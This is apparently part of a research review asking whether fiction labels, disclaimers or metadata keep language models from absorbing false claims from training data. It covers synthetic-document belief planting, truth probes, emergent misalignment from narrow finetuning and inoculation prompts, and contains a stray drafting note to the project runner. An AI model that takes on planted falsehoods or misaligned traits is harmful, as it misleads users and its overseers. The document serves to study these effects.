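The second explanation is that the model stores definitions under the two tags differently and learns to retrieve only the useful kind. The researchers tested one version of this by training a linear probe on the model's activity as it processed a question, to predict which tag the alias's definition had carried. The probe failed with the standard word order, so the model was probably not checking each alias's tag as it answered. It could discount a definition without keeping an accessible record of the label. A developer who asked such a model which of its beliefs came from labelled text might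 therefore learn nothing, even if the label had worked.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect more abstractly, as the model inferring the hypothesis that best explains the data. If a source's statements keep agreeing with other documents, for example, the source's reliability would explain the agreement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly suggest that the tags come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". They add that nobody could have predicted their results from this interpretation alone, because the training objective doesn't require the model to apply the learned meaning to new aliases.

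The effect doesn't depend on knowledge from pretraining. It appeared weakly in a small language model that the researchers trained from scratch on lists of numbers, and also in an image classifier. In the number experiment, the model trained on 12 questions per alias. With more questions it became much more accurate, but the definitions stopped making any difference, presumably because the questions alone were enough. A model can learn how reliable a label is only if the text under that label is useful for its training task.

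### Marking the useful part of the data

A label can also affect how much a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies and estimated how many bits the models stored. A fact with two equally likely values, such as the result of a coin toss, takes one bit. A model trained on each fact 100 times stored about one bit per parameter.

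The researchers then reduced the useful biographies to one eighth of the training text and filled the rest with "junk" biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people. Each junk biography appeared less than once on average, so the model had almost no chance to learn it. The table applies the published ratios to a hypothetical model with 100 million parameters.

| Times the model meets each useful fact | Other training text | Token on useful text | Useful information stored |
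|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | No | 100 million bits |
| 100 | Junk | No | 5 million bits |
| 300 | Junk | No | 33 million bits |
| 1,000 | Junk | No | 77 million bits |
| 100 | Junk | Yes | 50 million bits |
| 300 | Junk | Yes | 100 million bits |

Junk could thus cut the useful information stored to a twentieth. With a special token at the start of every useful biography, the amount stored fell only by half, and tripling the training removed that reduction entirely. The model learned from the data alone that text after the token was worth storing. Marking the junk instead, which is closer to what a fiction label does, also worked.

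However, this junk was useless, not false. No other document contradicted it, and the researchers measured how well the model learned the marked facts, not whether it rejected the unmarked ones. The experiment shows that a label can lead a model to use more of its limited capacity on some text and less on the rest. It does not show that a label stops a model from learning an invented claim that appears thousands of times in its training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li filled the same seven eighths with biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times, the model learned the useful facts with no loss, even without a token. A famous novel retold on thousands of web pages is more like this repetitive text than like the junk.

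### Web addresses as source tags

Allen-Zhu and Li suggested adding the web domain to every document in pretraining. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90 per cent of training, they put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document, but did not train the model to predict the name itself. They left the names out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched a standard model's average test score with 33 per cent less data. The researchers also tried replacing the domain names with meaningless codes, and concluded from the results that the names help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

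The trained model also responded to a web address in the prompt. On common-sense questions without worked examples, it scored 60.9 per cent when given the address of a trivia site and 53.6 per cent when given that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. With no address it scored 54.7 per cent, much closer to the 4chan figure. The model had learned that answers from different sources differ in quality, but it did not default to the best source when the prompt had no address. A fiction label could have the same weakness, because users don't label their questions as factual.

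Other researchers have found smaller benefits. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and compared several kinds of label. The table gives average scores over nine tests, with no label in the prompt.

| Label in training | No worked examples in the prompt | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
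| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |

Only the full web address improved the model's scores, and only when the prompt contained worked examples. Gao and colleagues' method brought no gain here, and Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in data, models and test software may explain this. Of the labels compared, the quality score is the closest to a judgement of the document, since it rates how educational the text is, but it didn't improve the model's scores. The full address contains no such judgement, but it identifies the source precisely enough for the model to learn what to expect from it. "Fiction" is a broad category, like the topic and format labels. Those labels did let the researchers steer the style and subject of the model's output, so the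 model had learned something from them.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study with artificial languages, also found that labels in pretraining improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. This is probably because a model used to labels has to work out the missing label from the prompt, and a short prompt contains few clues.

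Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, express this guess as a formula. If f is the kind of source, a model without a label predicts:

p(answer | question) = Σ_f p(answer | question, f) × p(f | question)

A model that has learned a fiction label well could still repeat the fictional content when answering a user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has learned the cake story perfectly as fiction, and gives 450°F with a probability of 90 per cent in a story and 2 per cent elsewhere. If it puts a 5 per cent probability on a user's question belonging to a story, it answers 450°F about 6 per cent of the time. If the user writes in a literary style and that probability rises to 60 per cent, it answers 450°F about 55 per cent of the time.

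Castillo and colleagues try to prevent such shifts by giving the model descriptions of the text through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. They also splice together segments of different training documents, so that the preceding text predicts less of what follows, which encourages the model to rely more on the descriptions. They tested control over the model's output, not its factual beliefs. But their reason for splicing also suggests a problem with labelling real fiction, because its style already identifies it as a story and a heading adds little information.

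Ordinary pretraining usually omits even a document's web address. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, argues that models must therefore distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. *MAPLE* (2026) recommends keeping information about a document's origin, after finding that it gave a modest but consistent benefit in pretraining on news text. It adds that such a benefit requires different sources to give competing answers that can be distinguished by their labels. The question "Who is the president?" can meet this condition because the correct answer depends on the country, but a question about a mineral invented in a novel does not, because only the novel answers it.

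### Credible names in false documents

If pretraining alone taught models to trust reliable-looking text, false documents that cite respected institutions should be more persuasive than those that cite nobody. Prompted by work on implicit meta-learning, Slocum and colleagues tested this by having Claude revise their synthetic documents with as few changes as possible. One version attributed the claims to real, well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed all names and signs of credibility. A fourth replaced technical language with everyday words.

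The first three versions planted the false claims equally well. The version in everyday language did somewhat worse on some tests, especially the side-by-side comparison. The researchers note that the descriptions in that test are highly technical and that the rewriting often made the documents more generic. The drop may therefore have little to do with credibility.

This result is evidence against the idea that Llama 3.3 70B learned during pretraining to strongly discount claims from unknown institutions. It is a weaker test of implicit meta-learning, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained their model on data in which one tag marked correct information and the other marked incorrect information, and Slocum and colleagues did not. They also varied the people mentioned inside the documents, whereas a tag marks the source of the whole text. A fabricated article can quote a real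 university, so a respected name is poor evidence of truth. Training so heavily on one claim could also have outweighed a modest difference in trust.

The disclaimers that failed on plausible claims also had no track record, because the model had no other claims from which to learn that text with this warning is wrong.

### What a fiction label would need

A model needs many different examples of a label before it can learn how reliable the label is. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used about 1,000 aliases for each tag. In their image experiment, the effect required at least 50 pairs and grew as they added more. Sutradhar and Roger used a tag to make a model accept false facts in its prompt, and the tag worked better on new facts as the number of training facts rose. Thousands of articles about a single invented baking temperature, all headed "this is fiction", would count as only one example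 because they all concern the same claim.

Other training data must also contradict the labelled content. For the cake story, that means text in which bakers use 350°F. Ordinary text contradicts some fictional claims, such as those that break the laws of physics, but it does not address most of them, for example that a minor character in a novel owned a blue bicycle.

Text about fiction may even teach a model to treat the fiction label as a sign of reliability. In these experiments, a statement is "reliable" if it agrees with the other training data, whether or not it is true. Reviews, fan sites and sequels agree with the original novel, so learning the novel helps a model predict them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could similarly come to trust conspiracy theories because so many documents support them.

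A developer could deliberately supply the missing evidence that the label "fiction" marks unreliable claims. The first stage of training would include a thousand invented claims headed "this is fiction", along with ordinary questions whose answers contradict them. The second stage would add new claims under the same heading, without such questions. If the model absorbed these claims less than it absorbed identical claims under a neutral heading, it would have learned to treat the label as a sign of unreliability, as models did with the random tags. The first stage would also need true statements under the "fiction" heading, in about the proportion found in novels, or the model might learn to ignore those too.

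## Why next-token prediction may not discount labelled content

Ordinary training data seldom contain enough evidence that fiction-labelled content is unreliable for a model to learn to discount it. Without that evidence, the training loss is no lower for a model that keeps labelled content out of its ordinary answers than for one that absorbs it. Whether the model absorbs the content then depends on which of several equally good solutions training happens to reach.

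### What the loss rewards

Take an article with content tokens c₁ to cₙ and put a heading h in front of it. The loss splits into two parts:

L = −log p(h) − Σₜ log p(cₜ | h, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁)

The training loss on a labelled document is the loss on its heading plus the loss on its article. If the article contains "set the oven to 450", the loss on the article falls when the model gives "450" a high probability after the heading. This holds whether the heading is "this is fiction", "this is false" or "this is true". If the heading made the model give "350" a higher probability instead, the loss on the article would be higher, and training would correct this.

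The model also soon stops learning from a fixed heading, because a token changes the model's weights less as it becomes more predictable. When 40,000 documents open with the same sentence, the model can predict that sentence almost perfectly after a small fraction of them. But the false claim appears with new wording and details each time, so the model keeps learning from it.

With a closing note n, the loss is:

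L = −Σₜ log p(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁) − log p(n | c₁, …, cₙ)

The sum over the article is now the same as for an article with no label, so the note cannot change the prediction of "450". The note can still affect the weights through its own term. For example, if it gives the true temperature, the model also trains on that temperature.

A closing note has an advantage over a heading because it trains the model to predict the label from the content. A heading only helps the model predict the content, so it doesn't train the model to produce "fiction" when the claim comes up. The probing experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues is consistent with this reasoning. Their probe could not identify an alias's tag when definitions began with the tag, but it could when the alias came first, because the model then had to predict the tag from the alias. The researchers connect this difference to the reversal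 curse. By analogy, a model trained with closing notes might generate the claim that cakes bake at 450°F and then add that this is fiction, while a model trained with headings might generate only the claim.

If every document on the subject carries the label, the loss also does not depend on what the model answers without it. Suppose model A gives "450" a probability of 95 per cent after the heading and 1 per cent elsewhere, while model B gives it 95 per cent everywhere. Both have the same loss on the labelled articles, but their losses would differ on an ordinary recipe with the figure 350°F. If each model puts its remaining probability on "350", the loss on that token is about 0.01 for A and 3.0 for B, so training on the recipe would push B towards A.

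Training on unlabelled text corrects only the behaviour that the text covers. Slocum and colleagues found that training on synthetic documents alone shifted a small Qwen model's internal activity towards the planted subject, even on unrelated web pages. They explain that this bias is useful during training because so many of the documents begin with the false fact. Training on the web pages in their standard mixture presumably discourages the model from raising the subject without the tag, but those pages seldom contradict the planted claim, so they do not correct the model's answers to direct questions.

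### A toy model of one label and one claim

A model with two adjustable weights shows how training can divide a lesson between the label and the claim. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from any study. Let z be the log-odds of the false completion "450" against the true one, "350":

- with the label, z = b + a·w;
- without the label, z = b.

Here b is the model's general tendency to give the false answer, "450", w is the weight attached to the label, and a is how strongly the model represents the label when it predicts the claim. Before training, b = −5 and w = 0, so the probability of "450" is 0.7 per cent with or without the label. Training on labelled articles continues until z = +3 with the label present, which raises that probability to 95 per cent.

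Each training step with step size η changes the weights by:

Δb = η(1 − p)  and  Δw = η·a·(1 − p)

The label's weight therefore grows a times as much as the general tendency, b. Together they must raise z by 8, so b rises by 8 / (1 + a²).

| Strength of the label, a | Rise in b | Final b | "450" without the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 94% |
| 1 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 2 | 1.6 | −3.4 | 3% |

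All three models fit the labelled articles equally well. When the label is weakly represented, nearly all the learning goes into b, and the model gives the false answer almost as often without the label as with it. Most of the learning depends on the label when it is strongly represented.

These figures are for plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the steps so that b and w would move by roughly equal amounts. The three probabilities would then be about 84, 27 and 9 per cent, a weaker form of the same pattern.

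Unlabelled counterexamples change the outcome. If recipes with the true temperature hold b at −5, the whole rise has to come from w, and the probability without the label stays at 0.7 per cent however weak the label is. But a weak label slows learning. To reach the same fit as it would if b could move, the model needs 26 times as much training on the labelled articles when a = 0.2, and only a quarter more when a = 2.

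The label's meaning plays no part in the calculation. "This is fiction" and "this is a true story" would have the same effect if the model represented them equally strongly. O'Brien and colleagues observed something similar with the new token that named a quarantine mode. Their model's behaviour depended more on the token's presence than on its meaning in context, and a prompt that negated the training prompt often still brought out the misbehaviour. The effect varied widely in strength between training runs and between the two sets of test questions. A user who writes "this is not for a story" could likewise bring back content learned under a story label.

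The toy model also covers frames that make the content predictable. If a frame raises the log-odds of the false answer to z₀ before any training, b rises by only (3 − z₀) / (1 + a²). Wichers and colleagues' formula has the same form, with k = 1 / (1 + a²). Even when a is 0.2, a prompt that states the claim and brings z₀ to +2 keeps the false answer's probability without the prompt at about 2 per cent after training. Wichers and colleagues' values of k are close to 1, which in this model would mean that the prompts were weakly represented, but they did not measure k for factual claims.

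### Fixed and varied labels

Nobody has measured *a* for a fiction heading. Zhao and colleagues measured a related quantity, the distance between a prompt and a model's default persona. When that distance was larger, the model's learned habits were more confined to prompts like those used in training.

*Shifting the Gradient (2026)* offers another indirect comparison. Its experiments drew inoculation prompts at random from a set of three, whereas earlier work normally used one fixed prompt. Smaller sets gave better protection. The toy model reproduces this if each prompt has its own weight and gets an equal share of the training. With a = 2, the false answer ends at 3 per cent after training with one label and at 17 per cent with three. With three labels, b still receives every update, but each label's weight receives only a third of them.

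Similar labels would share some of their representation, so varying the label should weaken its protection less than if the model represented each label separately. But fiction in a training corpus is labelled in many different ways, such as "a novel", "short stories", a chapter number or a fan-fiction tag, and often has no label. An experiment that uses one constant heading may therefore overestimate how well labels protect a model's factual beliefs.

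### Which solution training reaches

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) tested fiction labels directly by fine-tuning models on documents annotated as fictional both before and after the text. The trained models identified the relevant claims as fictional only about 9 per cent of the time, a result close to the top row of the first table. Because the annotations appeared at both ends, their position is unlikely to explain the low rate. A model can fail to call a claim fictional without asserting it, so this figure doesn't measure how often the models believed the claims.

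Penman then left the documents unlabelled and changed the training procedure. A separate module, Goggles, edits the gradients before they reach the LoRA add-on, so that the model takes a chosen stance towards the documents' content. Penman trains the module once for a given base model, stance and LoRA configuration, then applies it unchanged to documents it was not trained on. Models trained with Goggles called the content fictional about 91 per cent of the time. Their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and on TruthfulQA matched or exceeded the baseline, so the module had not simply damaged the models.

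The same kind of add-on can therefore store both a document's content and the information that it is fictional. Ordinary training evidently has an inductive bias towards absorbing the claim, meaning that it reaches this solution more readily than others that the data also permit. Penman's module shows that a different update leads to a different result, but it doesn't explain why the usual update leads the model to absorb the claim. In the toy model, this happens because b contributes to every prediction of the claim and so gets a large share of every update, unless something prevents it.

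Tan and colleagues suggest a related explanation for inoculation prompts, comparing them to gradient routing, a technique that masks gradients during training so that a chosen part of the network learns a trait. Goggles and gradient routing act on the update directly, whereas a label can only influence it through the text.

Attempts to find a narrower solution with ordinary training have had little success. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, a kind of training that also makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They tried several cosine and cyclic learning-rate schedules and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on the unrelated questions. Such a pair would have revealed a solution that fitted the advice without the wider damage.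 The differences they found shrank as they increased the evaluation sample, and none was substantial.

This evidence concerns misconduct in a single model, and the researchers cannot tell whether the runs all reached the same solution or different ones with the same fault. Another measurement suggests why learning spreads. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for training and evaluation prompts, and the shifts were more alike where the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more before training. A labelled article about cakes and a user's question about cakes presumably overlap a great deal, since they differ mainly in the label.

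### Unfamiliar format

The loss argument does not rule out other explanations of why labels fail. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models are less critical of text in document form, which would fit the finding that the instruction to pretend worked better in conversations.

Format cannot be the whole explanation, because plain disclaimers failed on plausible claims in conversations too. Models can also absorb falsehoods without training on raw documents. The fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1 did not offer document-style training, so Slocum and colleagues trained those models on conversations, and the false claims still took hold strongly.

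Format does affect how much a model absorbs. In another comparison, Slocum and colleagues replaced the synthetic documents with plain explanatory text that supported the same claims, and generated extra samples to match the number of tokens. The plain text planted the claims less effectively than the documents did. An apparent effect of a label could therefore come from some other change in the text.

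*An Emergent Mirage (2026)* reports experiments in which narrow fine-tuning made models misaligned, and a small number of well-behaved examples then seemed to reverse the damage almost at once. Differences in response length explained most of the reversal. When the researchers equalised the lengths while keeping the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

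Adding a disclaimer to a training document also makes the document longer and shifts the position of its claims. Comparing the disclaimer with a neutral preamble of equal length, perhaps about the document's typeface, would show how much of any effect comes from the warning's content.

### Learning rate

Labels might also fail because training changes the model too much. The most relevant evidence comes from Sutradhar and Roger, who tested three learning rates. Without the tag, their model kept its original beliefs only at the lowest rate.

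*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining (2026)* supports the idea. In its experiments, four models of about 1 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, were fine-tuned at a range of learning rates. Among models that had reached the same fine-tuning loss, those trained at higher rates did worse on material unlike the fine-tuning data. Low rates preserved more of the original model's abilities. The learning rate can thus influence which solution training reaches, even among solutions with the same loss.

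A low learning rate may protect the model's beliefs partly because the model learns less from the text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs (2026)*, researchers trained Gemma-3-1B at nine rates from 0.000001 to 0.0003 and asked it about events before and after its original cutoff. The model learned more from the new text as the rate rose to 0.00003. Its answers became much worse at the highest rate, although very high rates still improved its general capability. A developer who lowers the rate to keep fictional claims out could therefore also lose some of the true information in the same corpus.

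Sutradhar and Roger's result does not show how much the model had stored at the lowest learning rate. Testing belief with the tag present does not settle this, because the model could read the fact in the tag. An informative comparison would use a label that does not reveal the claim and train models at different learning rates until they predict the same labelled documents equally well. If the model trained at the low rate then absorbed less of the claim, the learning rate would have affected what the model learned, not just how much.

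The toy model predicts no such difference. Under plain gradient descent, the ratio of w to b depends only on a, whatever the step size. If learning rates matter at equal loss, real networks must have some property that the toy model lacks. For example, large steps may change how the network represents the label, which would shift a during training. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule and did not find a narrower solution. This is weak evidence against the learning-rate explanation, because they changed the pattern of rates over time and studied behaviour, not factual beliefs.

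### Learning in context and learning by fine-tuning

The third rival explanation is that models are generally worse at drawing conclusions from text they were fine-tuned on than from text in their prompt. To discount an article, a model has to combine "what follows is false" with "cakes bake at 450°F" and conclude that cakes do not bake at 450°F. A model can do this easily when both statements are in its prompt, but a model fine-tuned on them may learn the two statements without the conclusion.

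Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same data, mainly using Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one test, the model was given descriptions of invented celebrities with the name first, then had to choose the name that matched a description. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with the whole dataset in its prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning, because it always chose names it had learned to produce in training, regardless of the context in the question. A model that answers "450" regardless of the label under which it learned the number would be making a similar mistake.

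The prompt also had a large advantage on syllogisms built from nonsense words, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." Its advantage was smaller on a dataset of 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of categories, where the facts supported one another. Fine-tuning alone let the model reverse some of the relations it had learned from that dataset. The prompt hardly helped on the hardest questions, which were about categories for which the training data gave only the parent category.

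Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the gap by putting the training data in a language model's prompt, having the model draw inferences from it, and adding those inferences to the fine-tuning set. In many cases, fine-tuning on the enlarged set worked better than putting the training data in the prompt. The same method could be applied to labels by adding sentences such as "The 450°F figure comes from a story, and real bakers use 350°F". Training would then directly reward the model for predicting the conclusion, much as Raza and colleagues rewarded corrections.

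*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) found a similar gap using 75 hypothetical news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item reports that mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y)·y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more answered such questions well with the news in the prompt, but poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that the models had generated with the news in the prompt brought the larger models close to their prompted performance in mathematics and coding.

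When Park and colleagues placed the news before those questions and answers in the training text, the benefit almost disappeared. They call this contextual shadowing, and suggest that the news made the answers easy to predict, so the answers provided little training signal. The effect held for every model size and supports the view that the instruction to pretend worked partly because it contained the whole false story.

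Shadowing also suggests why a detailed disclaimer might fail. A heading that summarises the false story makes the later claims easier to predict, but if the model is also trained to predict the heading, it can learn the claims from the heading. If Slocum and colleagues did not mask the loss on their longer disclaimer, training on it may have taught the model the false story.

The gap between prompts and fine-tuning is not universal. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models (2026)* compared the two methods on artificial languages defined by formal grammars. Fine-tuning did better on strings like those in training, but the methods did equally well on strings of a different kind. Their inductive biases were also similar, though less so as the models learned the languages better. But extracting a grammar from many strings is a different task from applying one statement, the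 label, to another.

The models that ignored disclaimers on plausible claims had absorbed the claims from the same documents, so a general weakness of fine-tuning also doesn't explain why the claim spreads so much better than the label. One difference is that the documents restated each claim in many ways and described its consequences, while the disclaimer was a fixed notice and no document spelled out what followed from it. Varied labels, with their implications written out, might therefore teach a model more about what "fiction" means for a claim. But they might work less well as a trigger if facts behave like the traits in *Shifting the Gradient*, where a smaller set of prompts gave better protection.

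---

This note is for whoever runs the project and isn't part of the section. The brief asks for the two-phase experiment marked "(authors' post)", but I left it out because the supplied pages don't include it and the question about the refused paper is still open. The discussion of inductive bias uses Penman and Zhang and colleagues instead.

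## Whether absorbed content is believed or only repeated

If a model gives 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes after training on articles labelled as fiction, it may not believe the figure. Similarly, someone who has read the Sherlock Holmes stories will say that Holmes lived in Baker Street without believing that he existed.

A model that only repeats its training text could have a high belief rate, which is the share of answers that fit the trained claim. It would produce "450" after words like "cake" and "oven" but make no use of the figure elsewhere. A model that only pretends to believe the claim could also have a high rate, and this is harder to rule out. A model that pretends well also works out what the claim implies, so every further consistent answer fits pretence as well as belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* makes this objection to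 current measures in general.

The objection is correct for simple questions, because the untrained Llama model did well on them when Slocum and colleagues told it to pretend. A test counts as evidence of belief only if the untrained model fails it when told to pretend.

### Acting on the claim

Slocum and colleagues wrote three sets of questions that draw on a planted claim without asking about it. For the cake claim, the first set has the model write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a sample recipe. In the second, the model answers questions about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. In the third, it makes a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a chain of guesses, of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. That spending depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

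Models trained on synthetic documents used the false claims in all three kinds of test, although in the practical tasks they did so much less when the claims were egregious. The documents were in English, but answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean fitted the claims as often as English ones did. Belief also did not fall when the researchers surrounded a question with up to ten distracting clauses. A memorised link between "cake" and "450" would not produce these results. Models edited with AlphaEdit, which rewrites single associations in a model's weights, such as the one between cake baking and 350°F, mostly failed the same tests.

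Direct questions can also fail to show how shallow a belief is. In one comparison, every model trained on 40,000 texts, but the number of prompts used to generate the texts varied. At one extreme, all the texts paraphrased a single description of the false world. More varied prompts hardly affected the models' answers to direct questions, but greatly increased their use of the claim in answering indirect ones. Two models could therefore answer 450°F equally reliably when asked directly, even if one used the claim far less when answering indirect questions.

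The rates from different tests are not directly comparable because the judging rules differ. In the practical tasks, the judge excludes answers that show no specific knowledge of either version. On questions about consequences, an answer that fits the true version and mentions nothing from the false one counts as belief in the true version. Suppose 30 answers rely on the false temperature of 450°F, 10 rely on the true temperature of 350°F and 60 don't mention temperature. The rate of belief in the false version is 75 per cent under the first rule (30 of 40) and 30 per cent under the second (30 of 100).

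These results rule out mere repetition, but the model could still be pretending to believe the false claim. A model that was not trained on the documents also did well on the indirect questions when it was given a persuasive system prompt stating the claim.

### Challenging the model

Challenging a model better separates belief from repetition. Slocum and colleagues told models that their recent training had included something false, and told them to answer from common sense and first principles. Belief fell only slightly in the trained models, but substantially in models that had the claim only from a system prompt. The model told to pretend also did poorly once it had to scrutinise its own reasoning. Asked about the Kansas vote on abortion rights, the trained model still reported that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model gave the real result.

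In another test, the researchers put models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, on the assumption that a model trained to avoid harm would then stop pretending. The pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the trained model, at least for subtle falsehoods and for false events before the model's knowledge cutoff. This is some of the best evidence that training does more than teach a role, but it is not conclusive. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* warns that models will sometimes role-play harmful beliefs too.

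In a four-turn debate, a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, pointed out contradictions and tried to talk the trained model out of its claim. The trained models mostly kept to their claims and often defended them with details from the planted story. The difficulty of this test depends on the opponent's arguments. In the published Kansas debate, Claude mostly argued that a margin of 52 to 48 was too narrow to have had such immediate legal effects, which is a poor reason to think that the vote went the other way.

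Documentary evidence reduced belief in the planted claims much more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account. But a search result with the false account had a similarly strong effect on the model that had not been trained on the planted claims, which already had the right information. Models defer to authoritative text in the prompt whether it is true or false, so a model that abandons the 450°F figure after reading a recipe site may have believed it until then.

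Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and tried four ways of making it reason longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently reduced its belief in the claims. In one transcript about cakes, the model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. Models changed position during their reasoning in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. The researchers suspect that current training gives models little reason to question what they already believe, so a future model trained to question its beliefs might behave differently.

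### Where belief gives way

Slocum and colleagues published most of these results as charts, so the table gives directions, not rates.

| Test | More plausible claims | Egregious claims |
|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | High use of the claim | Lower |
| Warning about false training | Slight fall | Belief fails for some claims |
| Finding the falsehood in a text | Model usually misses it | Model often finds it |
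| Debate with a second model | Model mostly keeps the claim | Belief fails for some claims |
| Longer reasoning (Qwen3-32B) | No consistent change | No consistent change |

The clearest example of a single model both using and rejecting a false claim concerns gravity. Llama used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but rejected it when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku also used the law to solve problems but rejected it under closer examination. In some cases, models found more of the errors when the researchers attributed the text to another model.

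When a model had already been trained on an egregious claim, repeating the claim in the system prompt significantly lowered the model's belief in it, although repetition might have been expected to raise belief. Perhaps the explicit statement prompts the model to compare the claim with what it learned in pretraining, whereas an ordinary physics problem does not. If so, the model retains both the claim and the pretraining knowledge, and which one it uses depends on the question.

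The claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F is one of the egregious ones, so a model that gives this figure in answer to a plain question may still reject it when asked to look for mistakes. The belief rate from plain questions would then overstate how firmly the model holds the claim.

### Truth probes

A model might also represent a claim as false while defending it in conversation. To check, researchers train a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones. This truth probe takes the activity h at one layer, a long list of numbers, and computes:

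p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on statements known to be true or false sets the values of w and b. Slocum and colleagues used 200 statements that sort real things into categories, such as a statement that a named airline is a company. They then applied the probe to the planted claims and counted a success only when it classified the false version as true and the true version as false. For the cake claim, the probe had to classify 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

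Most claims passed the probe's test, except the most egregious. But claims given to the model only in a system prompt also passed. The probe therefore seems to detect what a model treats as true in its current context, and a model could treat a claim as true while only pretending to believe it.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the model's activity that separates planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects that they had not planted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. Including planted truths made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising synthetic training. The probe still picked out most of the planted falsehoods. It missed only the most plausible ones, which were all the claims about events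 after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

A probe may be able to distinguish planted falsehoods even if the model believes them. The synthetic documents use words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on traces of this. The researchers also broke the probe's direction down into recognisable features. Some of the features associated with planted falsehoods respond to conspiracy theories and geographical errors, and another responds to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling round the moon. Some planted claims may therefore resemble hypotheticals inside the model, even though no document called them hypothetical. It would be useful to know whether a fiction label strengthens this resemblance, because the model could then hold a trace of the label that does not show in its answers.

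### Spread to neighbouring beliefs

If bakers used 450°F, other things would have to change too, such as cookbooks and oven design. The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used truth probes to test whether planted claims also change a model's related beliefs. Its author fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on three sets of false documents. For each set, the author measured 20 beliefs that the planted claim should make more likely and 20 denials of those beliefs. The table gives average probe readings before and after training.

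| Model and claim | The claim | Its consequences | Their denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cakes | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| 8B, cakes | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| 3B, arithmetic varies by place | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| 8B, arithmetic varies by place | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

In the smaller model, training on the cake claim raised belief readings for the claim's consequences but hardly lowered them for denials of those consequences. If the model's beliefs were consistent, the reading for a denial would fall by as much as the reading for the denied statement rose. In the larger model, the reading for the cake claim rose sharply but the readings for its consequences did not move, which looks more like an isolated fact than a changed picture of baking. The arithmetic claim did spread to its consequences in the larger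 model, so size alone does not determine whether a claim spreads. The smaller model's readings also changed on unrelated statements, which makes the apparent spread of the cake claim less convincing.

These readings seem to conflict with the results from the indirect questions, where Llama 3.3 70B applied planted claims several steps away from the original subject. But that model was much larger, and the researchers judged its whole answers. A model can use 450°F when it writes code for an oven and still give no higher reading for a separate sentence about cookbooks.

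Training on false documents also reduced the separation between ordinary truths and falsehoods. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between average readings for plainly true and plainly false statements was 0.88 before training. It fell to 0.78 after training on the cake documents and 0.67 after training on the arithmetic documents. Training on neutral conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on ordinary mathematics problems lowered it to 0.75, so false content is not the only thing that can reduce it.

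In this experiment, beliefs with first readings near 0 or 1 moved more than those in the middle, though one might expect a model's firmest beliefs to resist training best. Noisy measurements produce the same pattern, because an extreme first reading tends to be followed by a milder one. But the unrelated statements showed no such trend, which is evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation.

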